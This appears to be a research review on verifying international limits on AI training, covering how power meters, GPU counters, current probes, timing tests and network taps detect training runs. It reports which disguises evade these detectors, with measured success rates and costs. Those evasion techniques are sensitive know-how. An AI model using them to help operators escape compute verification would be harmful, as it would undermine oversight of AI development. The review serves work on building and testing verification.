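| Mixing | Running more unrelated jobs alongside | none | not measured |

With a throughput overhead of 159 per cent, processing the same tokens takes about 2.6 times as long. The tracker detected at least 95 per cent of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. Two of the three exceptions used random pauses, and the third used the most extreme variation of work.

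The simpler tests did much worse. At stronger settings, seven of the eight disguises hid many windows from them. Varying the work per iteration hid 88 per cent without reducing throughput, so a developer could use it to evade a verifier who relied on a fixed-frequency test.

The researchers then tried a version of the same disguise in which the amount of work still varies greatly but its average stays the same as in undisguised training. This hid 73 per cent of windows from the tracker, more than any other disguise. It should not reduce throughput, because the chips never idle.

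A better detector would recover only part of the loss. When the researchers summed over all possible paths instead of using only the best one, detection rose from 28 to 36 per cent under the equal-average version and from 45 to 61 per cent under the version in the table.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested four disguises on single chips. They reduced throughput by between 28 and 69 per cent, but none of them varied the real computation per iteration. The paper tested the disguises one at a time, though an operator could combine them, and it did not cover asynchronous training.

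### Watching for a whole day

An operator who hides in 73 per cent of windows must stay hidden for thousands of windows over a whole run. To find out how long that could last, the researchers simulated 200 runs of 24 hours for each version of the work-varying disguise, giving the tracker 288 five-minute windows per run.

The researchers needed a rule for combining the windows that did not pile up false alarms. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into a factor:

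$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A score that 1 per cent of honest windows would match gives a factor of 5, while one that half would match (p = 0.5) gives 0.71. The verifier multiplies the factors as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. At an honest site the factors average 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. An undisguised run whose windows outscored all 5,000 honest ones would get a factor of 35 for each window and set off the alarm after two windows, or ten minutes.

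The rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest inference, which is consistent with the guaranteed rate of one in a thousand. But the guarantee assumes that the windows of an honest site are independent. At a real site, a background job that runs for weeks could raise the score of every window.

The rule detected the version of the disguise in the table within an hour in 68 per cent of runs and within six hours in all of them. It detected the equal-average version more slowly, in 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Of the 26 runs still undetected after a day, 25 had scores so close to an honest site's that the rule would not have detected them however long monitoring continued.

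Whether a run escapes detection depends mainly on its cadence, which the simulation drew at random. An operator who knows the detector would not choose at random, so 13 per cent may understate the chance of escape. However, the operator is not entirely free to choose the cadence, because it also depends on the size of the model, the size of the batch and the links between the chips.

### What the disguise costs in learning

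The disguise varies the work per iteration by changing how many micro-batches (the small groups of examples that gradient accumulation combines) go into each update. This keeps the chips busy but makes the model learn less from each token.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate, because other examples would have given a slightly different one. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured this uncertainty by the gradient noise scale, which in its simple form is

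$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here G is the gradient over all the data, and tr(Σ) adds up how much the gradients of single examples vary around it. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise, so an update can safely take a larger step. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient itself, more examples add little. In their model, an update on a batch of size B achieves a fraction B/(B + B_noise) of the best possible improvement. Dividing by B gives the progress per micro-batch, if B and B_noise are both counted in micro-batches:

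$$\text{progress per micro-batch} \propto \frac{1}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

In the small training runs of Kimpson and colleagues, the noise scale was about 14 micro-batches, and honest training used 8 per update. Each micro-batch's contribution is proportional to 1/(micro-batches per update + noise scale), which is 1/22 for honest training and 1/78 for an update on 64 micro-batches, or about 28 per cent as much. Micro-batches in very short iterations contribute slightly more, but those iterations process too little of the data to make up for the long ones.

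To measure the extra compute directly, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of educational web text under each disguise. Undisguised training reached the same loss as the equal-average disguise after about 207 million tokens, so that disguise needed 93 per cent more compute. It matched the other disguise after about 109 million tokens, so that one needed 267 per cent more. At equal throughput, a 100-day run would take 193 days under the equal-average disguise.

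The operator could try to reduce this overhead by tuning the training. When the researchers tuned the learning rate and two other settings separately for honest and disguised training, the overhead of the equal-average version fell only to 81 per cent. When they instead adjusted the learning rate to each batch's size, as theory suggests, the overhead rose to 116 per cent.

The formula fits these measurements poorly. It predicts an overhead of 163 per cent where the measured overhead was 267 per cent, and only about 25 per cent where it was 93 per cent. One reason may be that the formula assumes an ideal learning rate for each batch size. It explains why large batches are inefficient, but it is not a reliable way to extrapolate the overhead to a bigger model.

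Other research gives more reason for caution. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that does not make a model learn noticeably less per token. For language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it was several orders of magnitude larger than estimates based on the noise scale. It rose from near zero during training and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens, for both models, so model size mattered little.

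The amount of training data seems to matter more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the total number of training tokens. The formula gives a critical batch of about 250,000 tokens for a run of 400 million tokens, and about 30 million for a run of 10 trillion. The researchers used it only for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, so it may not hold for these sizes, especially the larger one.

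Disguising a run could take much less extra compute if the critical batch were larger. If it were 1,400 micro-batches and undisguised training still used 8, a batch of 64 would be 96 per cent as efficient as one of 8, and varying the batch size would take almost no extra compute. But a developer with thousands of chips would normally use larger batches to keep them all busy. If the undisguised batch were 800 micro-batches and the long one 6,400, the efficiency would again be 28 per cent. The extra compute for a frontier run therefore depends on how close its undisguised batch is to the critical size, which an experiment with 30 million parameters cannot show.

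### Would smoothing equipment defeat the tracker?

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough energy storage between the chips and the meter would erase the signature, but they did not simulate this. They did test the effect of suppressing a narrow band of frequencies in the power supply. Suppressing half of the signal in that band hardly affected detection, while suppressing 90 to 100 per cent near the middle of the searched range cut detection to between 45 and 63 per cent.

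Partial smoothing may be less harmful than it looks, because the tracker scores contrast rather than absolute strength. If a filter weakens the line and its neighbours by similar amounts, the line still stands out until it sinks into the meter's own noise. A rough calculation with the simulation's figures shows where that might happen. The training tone has an amplitude of about 125 W for each 850 W of peak computing power, and Jensen and colleagues' rack battery would let about 1.6 per cent of a one-second cycle through, or 2 W. The simulated meter has a random error σ of 4 W per reading, but each frame contains 320 readings. For a steady tone of amplitude a and N readings, the tone's strength relative to the noise in its frequency bin is

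$$\frac{N a^2}{4\sigma^2} = \frac{320 \times 2^2}{4 \times 4^2} = 20$$

The corresponding contrast is about 3, well above the threshold of 0.91, though an unsteady cadence would lower it. The prototype's filter alone might therefore not hide a run. The stricter setting needed for Alberta's limit would let through only 0.03 per cent of the cycle, giving a contrast of 0.007, far too weak to detect.

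The weak point of the simulation is its meter noise, which was assumed for illustration and not measured. A real building's meter would also record pumps and fans whose power does not pass through the battery, and their noise could hide a tone that the simulated meter would detect.

Meta's filler computation, which leaves no unsmoothed point to measure, is the more worrying case for a verifier. The closest disguise in the study is filling the dips in power, and the tracker detected every such run at every setting. But the settings went as far as complete filling, where computing and communication draw the same power. There, the tracker probably detected something else in the simulated trace, such as the random change in power level from one iteration to the next. A real filler might remove that too, and Ardestani and colleagues published no spectrum that would show whether it does.

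Nobody appears to have run the tracker on a smoothed load. Engineers test smoothers against grid limits, and even for that purpose *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance smoothing with large batteries as an open problem. In a follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson measured the current of a real GPU, but with a probe on the card instead of a meter on the building.

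A company with a smoothed cluster could help settle the question by recording the cluster's power supply 20 times a second during training and during inference, then asking someone who does not know which recording is which to tell them apart.

### Loads that only look like training

The tracker's false-alarm rate applies to a site whose inference has no regular rhythm. To test other cases, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that involve no training but cycle in a similar way. They also gave the verifier three decision rules in addition to the tracker, two of them fitted by machine learning. These rules combined several measurements of each trace or examined the shape of its waveform, and all three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly.

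Every rule scored all five loads as training in at least 97 per cent of traces:

- a full training cycle that throws away each update, so the model never changes;
- a computation of gradients without the update step;
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, with a similar cycle;
- a power controller that switches up and down at 0.4 Hz;
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts.

The simulation uses the same power trace for discarded updates as for training, so it was certain in advance that no detector that measures only power could tell them apart, however fast its meter. An operator with something to hide has no reason to run such a load, because it would only attract attention.

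Innocent loads matter more, and some are realistic. Servers that only process prompts, or that run a finished model over a large batch of stored questions, may repeat the same steps in unison. The A100's power management also produced a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the chip's load varied. That line should become less prominent at a large site, because the controllers of separate chips are not synchronised. Across 10,000 chips, a synchronous training line would grow 10,000-fold, but the controllers' line only about 100-fold.

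Searches for gravitational waves face the same problem, so physicists discard signals at frequencies where their instruments are known to produce lines. The researchers suggest that a verifier could keep a similar list for each site. The operator would have to let the verifier examine the equipment, and an operator who learned which frequencies were on the list could run training at one of them.

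The same difficulty arises if an agreement permits small training runs, because the tracker would find their lines as well. The verifier would then need to know how large a run is, and the total energy used is only weak evidence of that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing could be consistent with a perfect meter's readings. In the worst case, the hidden computing was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the whole period at the declared number format, because hidden work can use a format that runs faster and needs less energy per operation. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 per cent.

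## Can training hide from sensors on or beside the chip?

A building's power meter records the total power used by thousands of chips, and an operator can flatten that total with batteries or filler computation. A verifier could get a more detailed reading by measuring each chip separately. Kimpson and colleagues expect agreements to allow such close access only rarely, so they studied a meter on the building instead. Where an agreement does allow it, the verifier can read the counters built into Nvidia's GPUs or clamp its own probe around a chip's power cable. The counters report power, temperature and activity to software on the server. Two experiments in 2026 tested these methods on disguised training.

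### Nine counters, read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters from Nvidia's standard management library. They measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing to and from the server. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip, and none reveals a model's weights or data.

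The researchers made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. They trained a model in 867 runs and disguised 421 of these. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. No run used more than eight chips.

The researchers calculated 166 quantities from each 30-second window of readings, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it repeated. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified the window as training or not. The researchers divided the runs into five groups and tested each group with a classifier fitted to the other four. The classifications were right 98.2 per cent of the time. This test covered almost the whole collection, including the disguised runs,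 but the classifier could have been fitted to other runs with the same disguise.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the windows without training. A chip that did only lawful work would produce 2,880 such windows a day and so about 88 false alarms, or about 880,000 across a site with 10,000 such chips. Combining many windows, as Kimpson and colleagues did for the building's meter, would help less if the classifier got the same jobs wrong every time.

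Some lawful jobs look very similar to training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 setups without training, mostly ordinary inference, on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range for training, and it was closest to training when language models were processing prompts. They concluded that a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

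The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. When the researchers fitted it to eight of the nine models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate. A classifier fitted to a single consumer card was much less accurate, often falling below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a variety of hardware, but not necessarily from the chips it monitors.

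### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

The researchers fitted the first classifier only to undisguised runs. In each of five rounds, they then devised new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how often it still detected training, and refitted it with the new disguises included.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detected before refitting | Detected after refitting on other disguises only |
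|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96 per cent | 59–100 per cent |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95 per cent | 80–100 per cent |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57 per cent | 87–100 per cent |
| 4 | Combinations on one chip | 83–100 per cent | 98–100 per cent |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100 per cent | 99.6–100 per cent |
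| 5 | Using knowledge of the classifier | 6–100 per cent | 43–87 per cent |

Each range covers the different disguises of one type. After the researchers refitted the classifier with examples of the same disguise, it detected 100 per cent of the disguised training in every round. Before the refit, every round included at least one disguise that often evaded it. In round 3, the classifier from round 2 missed about half of the disguised training, even though it had learned from nine earlier disguises.

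To estimate how well the final classifier would detect an unfamiliar disguise, the researchers left out one family of disguises at a time, refitted the classifier to the rest and tested it on the missing family. The average detection rate was 95.2 per cent over 18 families. Including the two families from round 5, with detection rates of 87 and 43 per cent, lowers the average to 92.2 per cent. The weakest results matter more than the average, because an operator would not choose a disguise at random. Even without round 5, the lowest rate was 59 per cent, for a disguise that simply kept the chip less busy.

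Some of the 20 families are also closely related. The four that spread work over several chips all adapt two single-chip disguises from round 3. When the researchers left one out, its relatives were still in the data, so the result of at least 99.6 per cent mainly shows that the classifier can detect variations on a known disguise. Detection before refitting is a better guide to how well it would detect a new one, and for the multi-chip disguises that was between 71 and 100 per cent.

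Training on several chips seems harder to hide, though. A classifier trained without any disguised examples detected 72 to 100 per cent of it. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips. But none of the nine counters measures the direct links between chips, so the classifier could have detected that traffic only through its side effects.

A detection rate of 43 per cent may still be enough to expose a disguised run, because the verifier can check many windows. Suppose the classifier flags 43 per cent of the windows in a disguised run and 3 per cent at an honest site. After 20 windows, or ten minutes, the verifier would expect about nine flags from the disguised run and fewer than one from the honest site. But the 43 per cent is an average over three versions of the disguise. If the classifier nearly always detects one version and nearly always misses another,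 an operator who uses the second could stay hidden however long the verifier watches.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in the current through a cable, around the power cable of a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They recorded five seconds at a time at about 10 million readings a second. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters produce only 45 readings in five seconds. The probe does not register steady current or changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure average power.

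The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. They ran 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in four ways: inference, fine-tuning of all the weights, fine-tuning with gradient accumulation, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. They recorded each combination ten times. The other 250 recordings covered 25 activities unrelated to AI, including leaving the chip idle.

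Their classifier consists of two random forests, one to separate AI from other work and one to separate training from inference. It uses 30 features that do not depend on signal strength. On language models that were not in its training data, it sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for guessing "training" every time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the researchers reduced the data to 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier could use much simpler recording equipment.

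The optimizer update, which inference doesn't have, was the clearest sign of training. The chip does a great deal of arithmetic during the forward and backward passes. In the update, it does only a little arithmetic on each of many weights, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it can move numbers to and from memory. During the update, the current fluctuates less, and more of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies.

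Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four types of disguise on all 17 models. They measured how much the disguises slowed training on four of the models, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected after refitting on the other three | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
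| Splitting up the optimizer update, with inference in between | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 28–56 per cent |
| Throttling the chip | 74–92 per cent | 100 per cent | 39–42 per cent |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100 per cent | 99–100 per cent | 48–56 per cent |
| Mixing decoy inference with LoRA | 30–74 per cent | 48–88 per cent | 34–69 per cent |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they are wide partly because there were only 17 models. A 100-day run would take 139 days if it lost 28 per cent of its speed and 326 days if it lost 69 per cent.

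The disguise based on LoRA works better because the chip has few weights to update, so the update takes up only about 1 per cent of the recording. Most of the 30 quantities describe the recording as a whole and hardly change. The researchers therefore added a rule that looks for a single brief dip in the current's fluctuations. They calculated its depth as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar e_{20}(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)}$$

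where e is the strength of the fluctuations, measured every half-millisecond, and ē₂₀ is its average over 20 milliseconds. If the fluctuations usually have a strength of 10 and fall to 3.2 during the update, D is 0.68, which was roughly the median for this disguise. The threshold was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on how the researchers had fitted the classifier. The rule also requires most of the remaining signal to be below 10 kHz, because the signal of an idle chip is mostly at higher frequencies.

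With this rule, the refitted classifier detected 98 to 100 per cent of the LoRA disguise. But the researchers designed the rule after seeing that disguise, so the figure does not show how well the method detects disguises they have not seen. They set the threshold so that the rule would cause no false alarms in their ordinary recordings, but it added some when they tested it on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

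Each training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update. The researchers reduced gradient accumulation for three models to ensure this. Iterations in large runs may last ten seconds or more, so a five-second recording could miss the update, and a verifier would have to record for longer.

The study covers only fine-tuning on a single chip, with batches of two to eight short texts. A run on thousands of chips would also pause to exchange gradients, which might make it easier to recognise, but nobody has measured one with a probe. In the inference recordings, the models only processed prompts, whereas an inference site spends much of its time generating text.

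Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip, made with a much smaller language model and a different recording setup. The classifier refitted on disguised training detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it misclassified every recording of prompt processing as training. The classifier fitted only to ordinary work made that mistake in 2.4 per cent of recordings, but it completely missed one of the three hidden runs.

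### Who controls the reading?

The chip's counters are only as trustworthy as the software that reads them. An operator who controls the server can invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running another. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, a better classifier would not help, because its input would be false. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its own use.

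Whether this matters depends on who is trying to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari consider two cases. In one, a customer rents chips from a cloud company and tries to hide training from it. The company runs the server and reads the counters, which the customer cannot alter. A verifier who trusts the company could use the method on today's hardware.

In the other case, the cheat owns the chips and hides training from a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's results then depend on three safeguards: a way to read the counters that the owner cannot tamper with, a signed connection to the verifier that prevents replays, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Chip makers would have to build much of this.

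An outside probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator's software cannot falsify its readings. The operator can affect them only by changing the current, which means making the chip do something different. This reshaping always slowed the training in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

In exchange, the operator has to let inspectors attach devices to the power cables inside its servers. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require constant on-site monitoring and protection against tampering with the probes. A probe on the cable also misses the current the card draws through its server slot. Nobody appears to have tested whether one probe can monitor several chips.

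A cheap outside meter can at least check the counters roughly. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter at the wall socket. For undisguised work, the two were related by

$$P_{\text{wall}} \approx 0.97\,P_{\text{GPU}} + 76 \text{ W}$$

with a typical error of 38 W. If an operator reported an idle chip while it drew several hundred watts for training, the mismatch would be obvious. A replayed recording of a permitted job with similar power draw would pass the check.

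The wall meter also helped detect some disguises that used the computer's main processor heavily. In these, everything other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W in ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own counters do not record this power.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues consider the case where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip and has no probe. The verifier sends the chip a calculation and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with other work. The method needs neither the counters nor special hardware, but the operator must let the verifier run calculations on its chips.

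The researchers tried three kinds of calculation. The first is a search, by trial and error, for a number that passes a mathematical test. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, this took 19 seconds on average when the chip was otherwise idle and 52 seconds when it was also running a 7-billion-parameter language model. The time for each search depends on luck, so the verifier has to average many of them. If the times follow the exponential distribution that the researchers observed, an idle chip takes longer than 52 seconds in about 7 per cent of cases, and a busy one finishes within 19 seconds in about 31 per cent.

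A chain of calculations that the chip must do one after another has much steadier running times. The chain took about 5.1 seconds on the idle T4 and 9.3 seconds with the same language model running. Multiplying large matrices, which uses the circuits that do most of the computation in AI, took 2.3 seconds on an idle H100 and 4.7 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter model running. All three calculations have to run almost continuously to be useful, so they use power and slow down lawful work.

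The fourth test checks memory instead of speed. The verifier fills 60 GB of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that has to read that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's memory to make room for a model, the answer takes at least 350 milliseconds longer. The test hardly slows other work, but it takes up more than half of an H100's memory, even when the operator is honest.

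These tests show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not that it is training a model. The competing jobs in the experiments were mainly inference. The method could help a verifier confirm that chips declared idle are idle, but it is less useful at a site with declared inference, where chips are supposed to be busy. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds, measured no error rates and did not claim that the tests can withstand a determined operator. An operator could send the test calculations to spare chips of the same type, because the method can only rule out help from other types.

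### Are defenders favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially against training on several chips. They argue that disguises cost too much at frontier scale and that training needs extra energy that no disguise can remove. In their experiments, the classifier recovered completely after each round.

The recovery depended on having examples of the disguise. In the experiment, the same people designed the disguises and refitted the classifier, so they could train it on each new disguise immediately. A real operator would keep a successful disguise secret, so the verifier would have to train on disguises it invented itself, which might not resemble the operator's.

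The verifier can keep old readings, an advantage that the experiment did not test. Nine numbers a second add up to about 780,000 a day for each chip, or roughly 3 MB if each takes four bytes. If the verifier learned of a new disguise a year later, it could refit the classifier and search its records, much as Kitov did with the seismic recordings of June 2020. An operator would therefore need a disguise that also worked against later classifiers. The possibility of later detection might deter a state that would have to answer for a violation, but it would not stop a run that had already finished.

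Kimpson tried to detect training without using any examples of it. He recorded an H200 doing only declared work (generating text, processing prompts and idling) and fitted a detector that flags anything unlike those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of ordinary training and of training under five types of disguise. He then ran it continuously on a day's recordings with 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference. It detected every episode, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The detector raised no false alarms during that half-hour of text generation, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

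This approach depends on the recordings of declared work. Kimpson found that an operator who slipped a little training into them could stop the detector from catching some hidden training, without setting off any alarm. He therefore recommends that inspectors be present when the recordings are made and regularly test the detector with training that closely resembles the declared work. Recordings from a single day were also not enough. In an exploratory test, a detector fitted to them wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days.

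The verifier would also need recordings of every lawful job. At a site that runs many models for many customers, the list of jobs could be long and keep changing. Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip, and did not test the LoRA disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies or an operator who adapted to the detector.

The operator's knowledge of the detector matters as well. Rahman and Tajdari describe round 5 as a disaster scenario, comparable to an operator infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A researcher new to the field objects, in the LessWrong forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, that states which distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector. On this view, the 43 to 87 per cent from round 5 is the normal case. The researcher suggests publishing the method but keeping measurement times secret and random.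 That would make it harder to schedule training between measurements, but would not help against a disguise that works all the time.

The same post questions whether cost would deter everyone, since an operator with no commercial motive may be willing to pay and wait. Even a commercial operator may face a lower cost than Gargiulo and Kulp's figures suggest. All of their disguises except throttling slow training partly because the chip spends time on decoy inference. A company with real customers could run their requests instead of decoys and be paid for the work.

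## Can network traffic and heat be reshaped too?

Chips that train one model together exchange large amounts of data, and almost all the electricity they use leaves the building as heat. A verifier could measure both. None of the 2026 experiments on disguised training tried to hide the traffic between chips or a building's heat, so most of the evidence in this section comes from other fields, such as network engineering, computer security and satellite imaging.

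### What training sends between chips

Network traffic depends on how engineers divide the work among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, and the groups combine their gradients at every update. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, and the chips that share a layer exchange partial results many times per iteration. Large runs usually combine these methods.

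Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, estimate the size of the gradients and activations as

$$S_{\text{grad}} = P\,s, \qquad S_{\text{act}} = B\,T\,d\,s$$

where P is the number of weights, s the number of bytes per value, B the number of text sequences in the batch, T the number of tokens in each sequence and d the number of values that the model keeps for each token. Take a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes per value. Its gradient is 200 GB. A batch of 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, with 8,192 values per token, produces 2.1 GB of activations at each boundary between pipeline stages. The actual traffic also depends on the layout of the network and the method the chips use to combine gradients.

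Inference has no gradients to combine. If the same model processes prompts of the same total length, 2.1 GB still moves forward across each pipeline boundary, but almost nothing comes back, whereas in training the backward pass returns as much data as the forward pass sent. When generating replies, the model processes one new token per sequence at a time, so the activations for 32 replies are only about 0.5 MB per step. Some inference sites move more data, for example when one group of chips processes prompts and another generates the replies.

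Training traffic is also very regular. *HyGra* (2026), a paper on simulating data-centre networks, describes how traffic in a pipeline becomes steady once every stage is busy, falls to zero as the last micro-batches finish, and then repeats. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) exploits this repetition. Its simulator skips the steady periods, which makes it 120 times faster on one type of model, with an average error of 1 per cent in transfer times.

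Baker and colleagues include network taps in their proposal and compare two places to put them. Links between neighbouring chips carry terabytes a second over proprietary connections and would be very hard to tap. Links between servers carry about 100 GB a second and use more open designs, but a tap there sees less of the computation. Recording everything at that rate would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so they suggest storing random samples. They want to use these samples to check that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared, but they describe that analysis as an unsolved problem.

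A simpler device could count bytes without storing them. One eight-byte count every millisecond adds up to about 0.7 GB a day per link. The device would record the bursts and pauses in traffic even if the operator encrypted the data, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but an observer can still see how much data passes, when, and in which direction. During inference, chat services often send a reply token by token, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the token inside. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents in companies, summarises attacks of this kind. One attack reconstructed 27 per cent of a chat assistant's encrypted replies and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. Another study identified which model had produced the traffic with 97.7 per cent balanced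 accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each model.

The closest work on training concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *FLARE* (2025) infers the type of neural network from the encrypted Wi-Fi traffic of such devices, and *FLINT* (2026) attempts the same with 5G radio signals. In both studies the observer already knows that the devices are training. Neither tested whether an observer could establish that, as a verifier at a data centre would have to do first.

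A byte counter would probably be enough to detect an undisguised run inside one cluster, because the difference in traffic is so large. The operator has more freedom to reshape traffic on the links that leave the site.

### Training that synchronises rarely

A company that splits a synchronous run between two sites has to send gradients between them at every step. In 2023 researchers at Google introduced a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that avoids this. Each site, or learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps. The learners then compare how far their weights have moved and average the changes:

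$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}\right)$$

Here M is the number of learners, θ^(t−H) the weights they shared after the last exchange, and θ_m the weights learner m has reached since. A second optimizer updates the shared model, treating the average change Δ as a gradient.

Suppose two sites train the 100-billion-weight model together, and each step takes ten seconds. The last column of the table is calculated for sites that compress each value from 16 bits to 4.

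| | Every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data each site sends per exchange | 200 GB | 200 GB | 50 GB |
| Average per step | 200 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Average rate | 160 Gbit/s | 0.32 Gbit/s | 0.08 Gbit/s |
| Data each site sends per day | 1,728 TB | 3.5 TB | 0.9 TB |

Training traffic of 0.32 Gbit/s could be smaller than a site's ordinary traffic with its customers. A site that generated a million tokens a second and sent each in its own 200-byte packet would send 1.6 Gbit/s in replies alone. The training traffic would still be unusual, because it would flow equally in both directions between the same two places for weeks. But companies also copy data between their own sites for other reasons, such as backups.

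Google's latest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while the learners keep computing. The researchers calculated how much bandwidth a model with 5 billion weights would need if each step took one second and the chips spent 90 per cent of their time computing.

| | Two sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
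| Synchronising every step | 104 Gbit/s | 183 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 Gbit/s | 3.0 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, compressed to 4 bits | 0.43 Gbit/s | 0.75 Gbit/s |

The method therefore cuts the bandwidth by a factor of about 60, or 240 with compression. Compressing to four bits raised the loss of a 2-billion-weight model by 0.09 per cent, but compressing to two bits raised it by 32 per cent.

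The Google team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training was about as fast as it would have been in a single data centre, and more than ten times as fast as training that synchronised at every step. The researchers admit that this second comparison was contrived, because they had not reserved extra bandwidth between the regions, as a company planning a large run would.

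### What it costs in model quality

Synchronising rarely could make a model learn less well, because its copies drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. With two learners, a language model's perplexity was 34.1 when it synchronised at every step, 35.4 when it synchronised every 128 steps and 36.4 when it synchronised every 512. With four learners, synchronising every 128 steps did slightly better than synchronising at every step, so the smaller differences may be partly noise.

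The Google team found that Decoupled DiLoCo lost almost no quality compared with ordinary training. With eight learners, the two methods produced similar scores on text and image tests for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. A 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on the text tests with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1 with ordinary training. After some further training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary one on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). With 16 learners quality fell slightly, though the researchers expect larger models and more data to make up for that. They note that an earlier study by Acker and colleagues found a DiLoCo variant worse than ordinary training.

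*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) says that researchers had mostly compared losses and paid less attention to how well the finished models perform particular tasks. It reports that communication can be cut up to 500-fold for models of up to 10 billion weights, far fewer than the hundreds of billions in the largest models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for models with more than 100 billion weights and claims that it speeds up training on poorly connected clusters 357-fold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such methods, says they work better as models grow and outperform ordinary training in some settings.

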